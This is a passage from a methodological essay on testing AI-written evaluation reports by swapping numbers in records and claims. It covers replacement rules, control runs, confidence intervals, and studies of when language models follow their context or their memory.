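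The size of the replacement number also matters, and published rules for choosing it differ a lot. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) builds a bank of 76,953 names, dates and numbers from the Wikipedia passages of a question-answering dataset and sorts them into eight types, with 6,636 entries for plain numbers. A replacement must have the same type as the original and be between 0.3 and 3 times as long in characters. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) changes numbers in claims, not in sources, but its rule for random replacement, which allows any number with as many digits as the original, would work for either. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) shifts whole numbers of two to five digits up or down by 10% to 30%. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) shifts numbers by up to 20%.

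Applied to A's 357 passes, the rules give:

| Rule | What can replace 357 |
|---|---|
| Ju and colleagues | Any number in the bank that takes 2 to 9 characters to write, including one in words |
| Aarnes and Setty | 100 to 999 |
| Setiawan | 250 to 321, or 393 to 464 |
| Schuster and colleagues | 286 to 428 |

More than half of the three-digit numbers are above 500, so a uniform random draw would usually give A more passes than there were tasks. Aarnes and Setty checked every altered claim by hand and removed the invalid ones, and an evaluation tester would have to do the same. Setiawan's rule avoids impossible counts here, but it can't produce 331. All of its downward shifts leave A at least 20 tasks behind B, so it would never produce the close reversals.

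A change can also be too small to show up in the report. Moving 357 to 358 raises the pass rate from 71.4% to 71.6%, and "just over 70%" describes both. The old and new values need to differ at the precision the report is likely to use.

Dates need their own rule. Schuster and colleagues move years by up to 30 and exact dates by up to 365 days, and keep years between 1850 and 2025. For a language model's release date, 30 years is far too much, and a few weeks would be more sensible.

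Schuster and colleagues also directly tested whether replacement values are believable. They used fictional people, companies and products, so no model could know the right values. Each model saw two tables about the same entity that differed in one value, and picked an answer without being told where either table came from. If the original and altered values are equally plausible, a model should pick the altered one about half the time. The 13 models picked it between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because many of the models strongly preferred one position.

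The test is easy to apply to made-up evaluations such as the one of A and B. A tester would show a model two summary files, one with 357 passes and one with 331, and ask for A's result. However, a model may recognise a published benchmark score, and a lopsided result would then reflect its memory rather than a fault in the replacement. The average can also be near 50% even when some pairs contain an absurd value, so one of the researchers read every alternative and removed the highly implausible ones.

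### When the swap itself is broken

Even a replacement of the right type and size can leave a source that makes no sense, and automatic checks miss many such cases. Setiawan's audit is the clearest evidence of how many. He was testing whether small models decline to answer when a passage is misleading, and he built the misleading passages by swapping the answer. His program had already applied a long list of filters, including one that confirmed the original answer was gone. He then read 200 of the results, 100 from each of two question sets, and graded them:

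| Grade | Swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 118 | Mount Etna's last eruption moves from March 2017 to March 1997 |
| Borderline | 56 | "Don Shula" becomes "Linda Warren", but the next sentence still begins "Shula retired" |
| Broken | 26 | The Republic of Indonesia's opponent becomes Samuel Adams Brewery instead of the Dutch Empire |

Of the 200 swaps sampled, 13% were broken, with a 95% interval of 9% to 17%. In some, the replacement has the right label but makes no sense in context, like the brewery. In the others, the new date is impossible, as when a criminal's conviction comes before the crime. Swaps of organisations were broken most often, at 41%, because the label covers companies, sports teams and political bodies. For people and locations, the share was 9% to 10%. Setiawan graded all 200 swaps alone, so the interval accounts for sampling error but not for errors in his grading.

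Ju and colleagues report that all 200 swaps in their audit passed, but a program did the checking. It checked that the new entity was present and the old one absent, that the passage had changed, and that its length was reasonable. They acknowledge that these checks are necessary but not sufficient. Their method replaces every matching string, so when it changed Chicago to Amritsar in one passage, it also changed the Chicago White Sox to the Amritsar White Sox. In another of their printed examples, Sri Lanka is supposed to replace the Maldives, but the modified passage still contains "the Maldives". None of the six filters that every swap had to pass checked that the old entity was gone. The audit did check this, but it sampled only one of their two source datasets, and the Maldives passage comes from the other.

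A leftover mention of the old value invalidates a source swap, because a model that repeats the value may have read it there. The tester has to change every mention of the same fact and leave other facts alone. Replacing every "357" would also alter a runtime of 357 seconds or turn 1,357 into 1,331, and it would miss "143 failures" and "71.4%", which express the same result. If 357 remains in the record as a runtime, it is safer to swap a different number, since otherwise nobody can tell where a 357 in the new report came from.

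Names can also contain old values. *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (2023) is closer to report writing than the question-answering studies because its model turns structured data into text. The study made counterfactual data by replacing each entity with a random one of the same class. Its procedure for keeping dates in order didn't apply to events with a date in their name, so in one example someone born in 1975 takes part in a sporting event in 1970. Evaluation records contain many such names, and a folder called "modelA_357_passes" would still show the old number after the swap described above.

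Broken swaps can distort a follow rate in either direction. If 13% of 60 swaps are broken, or about eight, a careful writer that queried all eight would have a follow rate of at most 87%, while a careless one that copied anything could reach 100%. In Setiawan's experiment the distortion seems to have been small. His models answered 33.0% of the misleading questions overall and 34.1% of those whose swaps he had graded fluent or borderline. But the second figure covers only 174 of the 532 swaps, because he hadn't graded most of the rest, so the two sets differ in their questions as well as in the quality of their swaps.

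Dropping bad swaps also changes the mix of items left to test. Setiawan could build a swap that passed his filters for only 202 of 500 questions in one set and 330 of 500 in the other. Given the correct passages, models did better on these questions than on the rest, by 22.6 and 10.7 percentage points. In an evaluation record, a score that appears alone in one table is easier to swap, and probably easier to report, than one that feeds into a dozen averages.

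### Runs in which nothing should change

A language model's reports vary from one run to the next, and a second report may omit A's score or miscopy it even if the record hasn't changed. So for every swap, the tester should also have the model write the report again from the unchanged record.

Suppose a model reports any given number correctly 90% of the time, and the tester keeps only the numbers it got right in the first report. On a second run with the same record, the model will again get about 90% of them right, because being right once doesn't make it more reliable. If the follow rate is 88%, about ten of the 12 failures in 100 swaps would have happened without the swap. The useful comparison is between the follow rate and the share of unchanged runs that give the correct old value. The unchanged runs also show how often the replacement value, 331, appears by accident, which should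 almost never happen with a three-digit count.

Another control changes how the record is written but not what it means, for example by writing 71.4% as 0.714. Longpre and colleagues did this with names by substituting aliases. On questions the model had answered correctly before, it gave a different answer at least 15% of the time after these edits. They tested 2021 models, which were far weaker than current ones, and part of the effect came from the strict matching rule. Still, not every failure after a swap should be attributed to the model's attachment to the old value.

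*Beyond Success Rate* uses a fuller set of controls. Besides the original robot memory and the real swap, it tests an exact copy of the memory, a copy with every stored value moved by the smallest step the computer can represent, and a memory from elsewhere that contains the same task-relevant information. Comparing this matched memory with the real swap separates the effect of the changed fact from the effect of using a memory from elsewhere. The equivalent for the 500 tasks would be to replace A's log with one from another run that also had 357 passes. This kind of test also needs performance above chance before the swap, or there may be little effect to measure. On a task called Remember Color, the robot controller performed near chance even before the swap.

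It is best to leave the names of models and benchmarks alone in a source swap, because replacing names can lower a model's accuracy. *MemoReason* (2026), which studies how facts that models remember affect their reasoning about documents, compared the effects of replacing names and replacing values on 400 questions whose answers stayed the same either way. With only the names replaced, the accuracy of a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, fell by 3.8 percentage points, with an interval that excluded zero. With only the numbers and dates replaced, it fell by 0.6 points, with an interval from a fall of 3.3 to a rise of 2.1. That second interval does not rule out a fall of 3 points, which is another reason to run the controls.

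First, someone should confirm that the edited source gives the intended answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) does this for mathematics problems. It uses a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to solve each original problem, a version with changed numbers and a paraphrase. The answer should usually change in the version with new numbers and stay the same in the paraphrase. Evaluation records are simpler to check because a short program can count the passes in the edited log and confirm that there are 331, that 331 of 500 is 66.2%, and that B is ahead.

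### How many swaps are enough

One new report per swap is weak evidence about that swap. Ten reports from the original record and ten from the changed one, for example, would be stronger evidence. If 331 appears in none of the first ten and in nine of the second, the swap clearly made the difference. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of whether explanations of model behaviour hold up, similarly measures edits to a model's instructions by how much they change the rate of a behaviour. It counts a change of at least 50 percentage points as an effect and a change of 15 points or less as no effect. It gives changes in between neither label.

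Ten reports about one swap are still only one swap, however. To say how a model handles numbers in general, a tester needs many different numbers, and the uncertainty depends on how many. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), a study of how small language models copy numbers from their own written working into a final answer, uses the Wilson interval for single proportions. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent trials it is

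$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For a writer that follows 54 of 60 swaps, it runs from 80% to 95%.

That assumes the 60 swaps are independent, which they rarely are. If ten of them come from each of six records, then a record with a confusing layout may spoil several at once. A standard correction divides the sample size by

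$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of swaps per record and $\rho$ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical outcomes. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.3$, a value chosen only for illustration, the divisor is 3.7 and the 60 swaps are worth about 16. The interval widens to roughly 67% to 98%.

A tester can avoid guessing $\rho$ by using a bootstrap, which draws records at random with replacement, recalculates the follow rate, and repeats this thousands of times to measure the spread. The bootstrap has to draw whole records, with all their swaps and repeat runs, rather than single swaps. To compare the follow rate with the unchanged-record control, the tester should keep each record's swapped and unchanged runs together. *The Readout Shortcut* pairs its conditions this way, with 10,000 draws, although it draws single items. The bootstrap is unreliable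 with only six records. Sixty swaps from 60 records would be much more informative than 60 swaps from six.

A perfect score needs an interval too. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent swaps is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a perfect score is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if none of 60 swaps fail, the failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, or ten wrong numbers in a report that contains 200. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 swaps. If the 60 swaps come from six records, and swaps within a record always succeed or fail together, the tester effectively has six observations and the limit is 39%.

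### What a high follow rate shows

If a model follows nearly all swaps and the controls give the expected results, then its reported values depend on the record, and it isn't reciting those scores from memory or making them up. Because the tester changed the record, this conclusion is about cause, which agreement between reports and records alone could not establish. The conclusion applies only to the kinds of numbers swapped and the instructions used. A model that follows every swap when it has one short summary file might not do so at the end of a long project with hundreds of files.

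A high follow rate doesn't show that the model understands what the number measures. *The Readout Shortcut* finds that small models doing arithmetic often copy their final answer from a certain position in their working. Similarly, a report writer that always took its headline score from the first row of the summary would follow every change to that row. The tester can catch this by listing B above A without changing any values, then checking that the report still credits A with 357 passes.

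It also doesn't show that the number is attached to the right result. Suppose the model had read the wrong row and written "Model B passed 357 of 500 tasks". After the swap it would write "Model B passed 331", which is still wrong even though it depends on the record just as closely. The first check removes such a number if the tester compares the whole claim with the record, but not if a program only searches the files for 357. The follow rate doesn't cover numbers that this check has removed.

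That gap matters because most of the unsupported numbers in the hand-labelled sample from *Into the Unknown* were misattributed. Suppose a report gives A's lead over B as 2.0 points because the model copied the standard error from the line above. After the swap, that standard error is 2.1, so the report would give the lead as 2.1 points even though A is now behind. A scorer that checks only for the new standard error would count this as a success.

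## When a model reports what it remembers or expects

When a model still reports the old value after a swap, it may be reporting a *memorised value*, such as a published score from its training data. Or it may be reporting an *expected value*, a number or ranking that seems right for the kind of model being evaluated, whether or not anyone published it.

Suppose a tester changes GPT-6 Astra's Standard-harness score from the published 62.7% to 57.2%. A writer that relies on memory would report 62.7%. One that relies on expectation might report "around 60%", or copy 57.2% correctly but still call Astra the leader when another model in the table has 59%. The persistence rate counts only the exact old value, so it mostly detects memory. Expectation is more likely to produce a third value, or a sentence with the new numbers and the old ranking.

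A model can remember only results that were public before its training ended. It can't have memorised the scores from an evaluation that finished this morning, so errors from memory are most likely in the published scores included for comparison. The model's expectations can distort both the new scores and the published ones.

### Memorised answers in the early experiments

Longpre and colleagues mostly tested T5, a family of Google language models, after training it on a question set called Natural Questions. When they swapped the answer in a passage, the model rarely gave the new answer more than half the time, and it gave the old one up to 20% of the time. A version they trained on news questions gave the old answer up to 75% of the time.

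The memorization ratio (old answers as a share of old and new answers combined) was 27.1% on test questions whose answers also occurred in the training set, and 1.5% on questions whose answers didn't. Larger models did worse. On questions whose answers occurred in the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

That trend did not continue. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) found in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* that training could nearly eliminate the problem. They used a T5-based system that reads up to 100 passages per question, and changed the answer in every passage that mentioned it. On Natural Questions, the system gave the old answer 2.4% of the time, and the memorization ratio was 3.6%.

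A version trained with 50 passages returned the old answer only 0.3% of the time when given just one, so reading 100 passages doesn't seem to explain the result. Chen and colleagues conclude that it depends on how often the passages contained the answer during training, which was 48.5% of the time with one passage per question and 86.8% with 50. When the passages usually contain the answer, the model learns to look for it there. Longpre and colleagues got a similar improvement by adding swapped passages to the training data, which cut the ratio on familiar answers from 27.1% to 1.9%.

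However, even the 100-passage system gave the new answer only 64.5% of the time. About a third of its answers matched neither the old answer nor the new one.

These percentages are easy to mix up. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), which tries to reconcile the contradictory rates in this literature, lists the 2021 result as a "47% parametric hold", meaning that the model kept its memorised answer 47% of the time. In the table where Chen and colleagues reprint that result, 47% is the share of questions on which the model gave the *new* answer, and the share for the old answer is 17%. The 47% "hold" may come from another condition, but it looks misattributed.

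### Larger changes and more confident models

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, studied when a model keeps its own answer and when it accepts a different one from a document. They asked six models 1,294 questions, first with no document and then with a document in which they had altered the answer. They multiplied drug doses, sports records and figures from the news by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to 100, and replaced names and places with similar, fictitious or absurd ones.

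One question asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine. The document gave 30 mg, but GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. When the researchers changed the document to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg. When they changed it to 3, 12 or 300 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 mg again.

The results depend heavily on which side was right to begin with:

| Model | Own answer right, document altered: kept own | Adopted altered value | Own answer wrong, document right: kept own | Adopted correct value |
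|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 4.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 5.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 7.4% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 4.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 5.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 4.1% | 79.3% |

(The remaining answers matched neither.)

The left half of the table resembles a source swap on a published score that the model knows. The rates there are higher than a well-built swap would give, because many of the altered values were wildly wrong, and models adopted a value less often the further it was from their own answer. Models also adopted the document's value less often when they were more confident. For every 10-point rise in the probability a model had assigned to its original answer, its chance of adopting the document's value fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

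GPT-4 also followed the document more often when told to stick to it strictly than when invited to use its own judgement. GPT-4o kept 35.5% of its correct answers, which rose to 53.5% when four related documents were added. Some of those documents may have contained the true value, so the increase may not be due to memory.

Wu and colleagues wanted models to reject wrong documents, but someone testing a report writer wants it to report what the record contains. A good *ClashEval* score can therefore be a bad sign for a report writer. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reuses 10,942 *ClashEval* records, 89% of which have an altered document. The method with the highest total score never reads the document and scores almost the same whether the document is right or wrong, so a tester who chose a report writer by that total would pick one that never opened the record.

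### Expectation without a remembered number

A result can conflict with a general belief even if the model has never seen a score for it. For example, a record might show a small model beating a large one from the same company.

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of conflict with about 1,000 school science questions. For each one, a language model wrote several paragraphs of false evidence for a wrong answer, such as the claim that a branch floats because wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly with no text. When it was given the false text and told to use only the information provided, it gave the text's answer 47.5% of the time. People who read a sample of the texts found the intended answer 95% of the time.

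School science is so familiar that GPT-4o may have been recalling answers to those exact questions. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of expectation. Its 48 puzzles ask for the assignment that satisfies the most constraints. GPT-5.6 Terra found it in 73% of the purely formal versions and 60% of the versions with neutral biological content. When the biology favoured a different answer, Terra's success rate fell to 27%. The researchers treat these figures as descriptive, partly because Terra already failed over a quarter of the formal puzzles. But the fall from 60% to 27% is large, and unfamiliar vocabulary is unlikely to explain it because both versions are about biology.

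### Altered tables and newer models

Evaluation records are mostly tables. Wang and Liu (2026) tested whether models read tables or recall facts in *The Table Says Otherwise*. They took a database of football players, clubs and countries and made a second version in which they changed details such as capitals, stadiums and birth dates. They wrote 214 question templates and used each one once with each version. The simplest questions ask for a single cell, such as a country's capital. Harder ones connect several tables, for example by asking for the capital of a player's country. The hardest also require filtering, counting, comparing or putting events in order.

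| Model | Single cell (61 questions): real → altered | Connected tables (79) | Connected tables with further steps (74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4% → 100% | 94.9% → 88.6% | 94.6% → 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100% → 100% | 94.9% → 84.8% | 77.0% → 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4% → 96.7% | 89.9% → 69.6% | 66.2% → 55.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5% → 68.9% | 78.5% → 35.4% | 40.5% → 31.1% |

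The two commercial models read every altered cell correctly, and their accuracy fell only when they had to use the cells to work out an answer. Copying a pass rate from a summary into an evaluation report is like answering the single-cell questions. Naming the best model among the runs completed before March is more like answering the hardest ones. A test that changes only headline scores could therefore miss the sentences where a model is most likely to rely on what it remembers instead of the altered data.

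The gaps don't prove that the models were recalling facts. Wang and Liu didn't ask the questions without the tables, so they don't know which facts each model knew, and they didn't count how many wrong answers matched the original database. They plan to do both. They also made many of the changes by swapping values between rows. If France loses Paris to another country, a model that answers "Paris" may have read the wrong row. However, many of the explanations they read behind changed answers appealed to real-world knowledge. The samples are also small, and Gemini's drop on the hardest questions is a difference of four answers.

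Newer models seem to be better at reading a single value, since a 2021 model gave the new answer about half the time and GPT-5.4-Mini gave it every time. But the studies used different questions and instructions, and other recent results are mixed. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) gives five models text that conflicts with what they know and finds that the GPT and Claude models keep their own answers most often. But in an experiment by Sun and colleagues (2025), cited in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, GPT-5.2 gave up its own knowledge too easily. Its accuracy on questions that called for that knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it also saw a highly plausible false text. No single persistence rate describes current models, and none of these experiments includes GPT-6 Astra.

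None of these papers changes the results in evaluation logs and then has a model write the report again. The causes they identify should also apply to report writing, because the model still has to choose between what it reads and what it already believes, but the rates will probably differ. A report of a new evaluation contains mostly numbers that no model could have memorised, which should reduce persistence. But a report is also much longer than a one-line answer and draws on more files, and the football results suggest that models follow altered data less reliably as the work gets harder.

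### Does the old value show that the model ignored the record?

The inference seems simple: the report kept the old value, so it wasn't grounded in the record. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

1. The changed record reached the model.
2. The model couldn't read the old value anywhere after the swap.
3. The old value didn't come back by accident.
4. A model that used the record would have reported the new value.
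5. Therefore, the model didn't use the record for this claim.

A command log can establish the first premise. The third holds because a precise value such as 62.7% rarely matches the recorded result by chance. The second and fourth premises are harder to establish.

"Grounded" can also mean either that the record supports a claim or that the record caused it. After a complete swap, the record no longer supports the old value, however the model arrived at it. The argument above is about the cause, and it can fail in three kinds of cases.

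**The new value is absurd.** If a tester changes 357 passes out of 500 to 3,570, a model that writes "357" has probably read the file and treated the extra zero as a typo, which violates premise 4. Models do treat implausible values differently. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a name or place, their model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those it had trained on.

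A tester can tell whether a model doubts the file or ignores it by changing the recorded number by different amounts. A model that ignores the file will report 357 whether the file has 349, 331 or 3,570, while one that reads the file and doubts it should accept 349 and 331 but reject 3,570, as GPT-4o did with some of the drug doses. Silently correcting 3,570 is still poor reporting, because the reader never learns that the file is wrong.

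**Another copy of the old value remains.** This breaks premise 2 and is a serious risk when an agent can open files. For example, a tester might change model A's passes from 357 to 331 in the summary but not in the log. An agent that counts the passes in the log and reports 357 has done what a careful writer should, but its answer is counted as a failure in the persistence rate.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, separated what an agent's history states from what is really there. They used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps with a shared database. They stopped an agent just after it had written something to the database, and edited its history to show that the write had succeeded or failed. Separately, they set the database to its state before or after the write. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over.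 Across 65 tasks and 1,040 runs, the models completed the whole task this often:

| | History shows success | History shows failure |
|---|---|---|
| Write missing from database | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Write present in database | 48.9% | 38.5% |

The models did better when the history matched the database, but they could also detect a mismatch. When the history showed success, they repeated the request in 52.7% of runs if the write was missing from the database and in 10.4% if it was present. They started from the same text in both cases, so the difference must come from what they found in the database.

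The experiment scored completed tasks, not reports, and the two histories differed in more than their accuracy, since the failure message also included an explicit statement that no data had changed. But the experiment shows why editing the visible history isn't enough to control what information an agent has. In a second experiment, the agent had saved a wrong value, and Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote its history as if it had saved the right one. The models that took over then got 44% of the next values right, compared with 50% when they were given the original history. Adding a note that explained the mistake raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note.

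Leftover copies of an old value are especially troublesome when that value is well known. When Chen and colleagues changed the answer in only some of the passages, their system preferred whichever answer matched its memory. Repetition matters even when a model has no memory of the subject. Schuster and colleagues showed models two conflicting tables about fictional subjects, one credited to a government source and the other to a social media user. The models preferred the government table, but all 13 switched to the social media table when it was printed twice. An old score left in three files could likewise outweigh a new score in one.

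**The model detects the edit.** A model that can recall Astra's published score may treat the 57.2% in the file as a mistake or a test and report 62.7% instead. This violates premise 4 as well, since the model had to read the record to detect the conflict.

A model's report may not reveal whether it noticed a conflict. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* compares what models write in their reasoning with what they tell the user. Gemini and the two open-weight models mention the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in their explanation to the user, while Claude does the opposite. A tester who reads only the report or only the reasoning would therefore miss cases in which the model noticed the conflict.

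Every model in that study was more likely to keep its own answer when it flagged a conflict, but Gemini and Qwen often flagged the conflict and still adopted the text's answer. The best response for an evaluation report is to do the same, giving the recorded 57.2% and adding that the published score is 62.7%.

A tester could ask for such warnings, but doing so can make models less accurate. Ming and colleagues told models to answer "conflict" if their documents disagreed, then gave them documents that didn't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. It's better to use plausible replacements, which models seem less likely to notice. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, models least often flagged the questions that misled them most.

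The inference is therefore strongest when the change is modest, no copy of the old value remains, and neither the model's report nor its reasoning mentions a conflict. A model that still reports the old value under those conditions is probably relying on memory or expectation.

### Following an unfamiliar record is easier

Even if the model passes by following all 60 swaps in records of made-up models on a made-up benchmark, it might not follow a change to ARC Prize's table, because the made-up records contain no results it could have remembered.

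In the early experiments, the model gave old answers far more often when they had appeared in its training data. The *ClashEval* questions also differ in familiarity. Without a document, GPT-4o correctly answered 62.8% of the questions about Olympic records and 8.8% of those about recent news, so a swap in a news article rarely conflicts with a correct memory.

Models may be unusually likely to keep a benchmark score they remember when a text gives a different one. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments on which facts a model will change in response to a text. Models resisted changing facts that vary over time, and this property was the strongest and most consistent predictor of resistance, ahead of the fact's popularity. Scores change with every new harness and model version, and a model may have seen several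 for the same name. The experiments used general questions, though, so the pattern would still need to be tested on scores.

### The same record with real and invented names

The most direct way to separate memory from other causes is to run the same swaps under real and invented names. *MemoReason* does something similar with documents, filling the same templates with real or fictitious facts so that the layout and reasoning stay the same. Some earlier comparisons used a fictitious dataset and a different factual one, so any gap between them could have come from differences in question difficulty.

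For an evaluation, the tester would build one record and make two versions. One describes GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and the other describes, say, "Velmora 2" on "GridTrail", with identical numbers. The model writes reports from each version before and after the swap. Here is how to read the results for a swapped score:

| Real names | Invented names | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New value | New value | The model reports the record under either name |
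| Old value | New value | It remembers the published score, or expects it from that model |
| Old value | Old value | A copy of the old value remains, or the swap never reached the model |
| New value | Third value or omission | The unfamiliar names make the record harder to use |

To measure the effect over many swaps, let $U$ be the share of reports that give the right value when the record is unchanged, and $F$ the follow rate. The extra cost of a swap under real names is

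$$\Delta = (U_{\text{real}} - F_{\text{real}}) - (U_{\text{invented}} - F_{\text{invented}})$$

If the shares are 98% and 80% for real names and 93% and 91% for invented ones, then $\Delta$ is $18 - 2 = 16$ points. Comparing only the two follow rates, 91% and 80%, would give 11 points. This would understate the effect, because the invented names make the reports slightly worse even without a swap.

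The tester should also compare each real-name swap with its invented twin. Suppose that in 60 pairs the old value returns nine times under the real name only and once under the invented name only. If the names made no difference, either name would be equally likely to be the one that failed, and a split at least that lopsided would happen about 2% of the time. (This assumes independent pairs, which again means using many records.)

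It also helps if the record's original value differs from the published one. Suppose the published score is 62.7%, the original record describes a repeat run that scored 60.1%, and the tester changes the recorded score to 57.2%. If the model reports 62.7%, that suggests memory, because neither version of the record contains that number. If it reports 60.1%, that suggests a leftover copy of the original value. Before the test, the tester should ask the model for the published score without showing it a record, to check whether it remembers the score.

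A real name can prompt a model to recall a score or to expect one, so separating the two also requires a test with invented names. Most readers would guess that "Velmora 2" beats "Velmora 2 Mini". The tester can make one swap that puts the full model ahead and another that puts Mini ahead by the same margin. If the reports are right after the first swap and wrong after the second, memory can't be the reason, because neither model exists.

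## Changing a number in the claim to test the checker

A source swap tests the writer, and a claim swap tests the checker. The record stays fixed while the tester asks the checker about a correct claim and a corrupted copy of it. In the record of the 500 tasks, this claim is correct:

> Model A passed 357 of 500 tasks (71.4%).

In a separate session, the checker gets the same record with this claim:

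> Model A passed 331 of 500 tasks (66.2%).

The checker should accept the original claim and reject the one with the changed number. The result doesn't measure the accuracy of the model that wrote the report, because the tester introduced the error. The tester changes only claims that were correct, so a model that invents half its numbers would do as well as a careful one.

The test needs the checker's verdicts on both the true claim and the false one. A checker that accepts both isn't comparing the number with the record. A checker that rejects both may be doing so because of the wording, so its rejection of the false claim doesn't show that it detected the error.

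The tester changed the percentage along with the count because a checker could reject "331 of 500 tasks (71.4%)" without opening the record, since the two numbers disagree. A checker could also reject an implausible number without the record. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), a study based on newspaper corrections, found that language models are good at detecting wrong digits and units, and suggests that they do it from general knowledge. A simple control is to show the checker both the true and false claims without the record. If it still rejects the false one more often, something in the claim itself reveals the error.

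### Catching errors without rejecting everything

Two rates describe a checker, sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{wrong claims rejected}}{\text{all wrong claims}}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{\text{correct claims accepted}}{\text{all correct claims}}$$

A checker that rejects everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Some real checkers come fairly close. *AtomCite* (2026) tested programs that decide whether a cited page supports a claim. One that worked from plain text extracted from the page image caught 99.7% to 99.8% of the errors that human annotators confirmed, but it also rejected nearly half of the claims that the page did support.

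*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with language models that review class diagrams, which show the kinds of things in a system, such as patients and bookings, with their properties and relationships. The researchers planted defects in diagrams and asked each model to list whatever didn't match a written description. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.3-Codex caught nearly the same share of the defects, 86.6% and 87.1%, but on diagrams with no planted defects, experts judged 63.7% of Codex's complaints valid and only 35.5% of GPT-5-mini's. A model that lists many problems is more likely to include the planted one by chance. The gap in valid complaints is wide, though the percentages are rough because the experts' initial labels agreed on only 65% of the complaints.

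The unchanged claim is the minimum control for specificity. On its own it is too easy, because a checker that searches the record for "71.4%" will accept the original and reject everything else, including "0.714". A tester therefore also needs harmless rewrites, which change how a number looks but not whether the claim is correct. Each one should have a harmful twin in the same form, so that the checker can't get by on treating every rewrite as an error:

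| Form | Still correct | Now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal fraction | 0.714 | 0.741 |
| Rounded percentage | 71% | 72% |
| Number words | three hundred and fifty-seven | three hundred and seventy-five |
| Range | between 70% and 75% | between 75% and 80% |
| Count of failures | 143 failed | 134 failed |

### FactCC: swaps as training data

The method began as a way to train checkers. In 2019, programs that summarised news articles often got facts wrong, and paying people to label enough examples to train a checker was too expensive. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, used a program to generate the examples instead. The program took sentences from articles and labelled them correct, because the articles contained them. It made more correct examples by translating sentences into another language and back, and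 incorrect ones by swapping a name, number, date or pronoun, or by adding or removing a "not". The researchers trained a checker called FactCC on the resulting 1,003,355 examples, of which 50.2% were incorrect.

The program took replacement names and numbers from the same article, so a checker couldn't find the error just by looking for a value missing from the article. But the program put all names in one group and all numbers and dates in another, so it could swap in the wrong kind of name. It changed "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" to "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which a reader can reject without seeing the article.

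On 503 sentences from real machine-written summaries, FactCC had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 74.15%. The same kind of model scored about 52%, barely above chance, when trained on existing datasets for related tasks, so the artificial errors were useful for training. Kryściński and colleagues read the sentences that FactCC got wrong and found mostly violations of common sense, which people notice easily but are hard to produce with a swapping rule.

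*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) points out that this approach assumes corrupting text by rule yields useful examples of false summaries. One reason to doubt this assumption is that some of the corruptions are easy to detect. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022) gave 14 language models a choice between a correct summary and one with a FactCC-style number swap. The models chose the correct one 85.3% to 98.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, chose correctly 86.8% of the time. Number swaps were still the hardest of the five kinds of corruption for 12 of the 14 models.

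### NumPert: six ways to change a number

Aarnes and Setty built NumPert in November 2025 to test checkers, not to train them. They gave ten language models 260 true claims and 604 false ones from fact-checking organisations, each with evidence, and asked whether each claim was true or false. The models were GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1-32B, Qwen3-32B, two sizes of Llama and Mistral-7B. All are much less capable than the models that write reports today.

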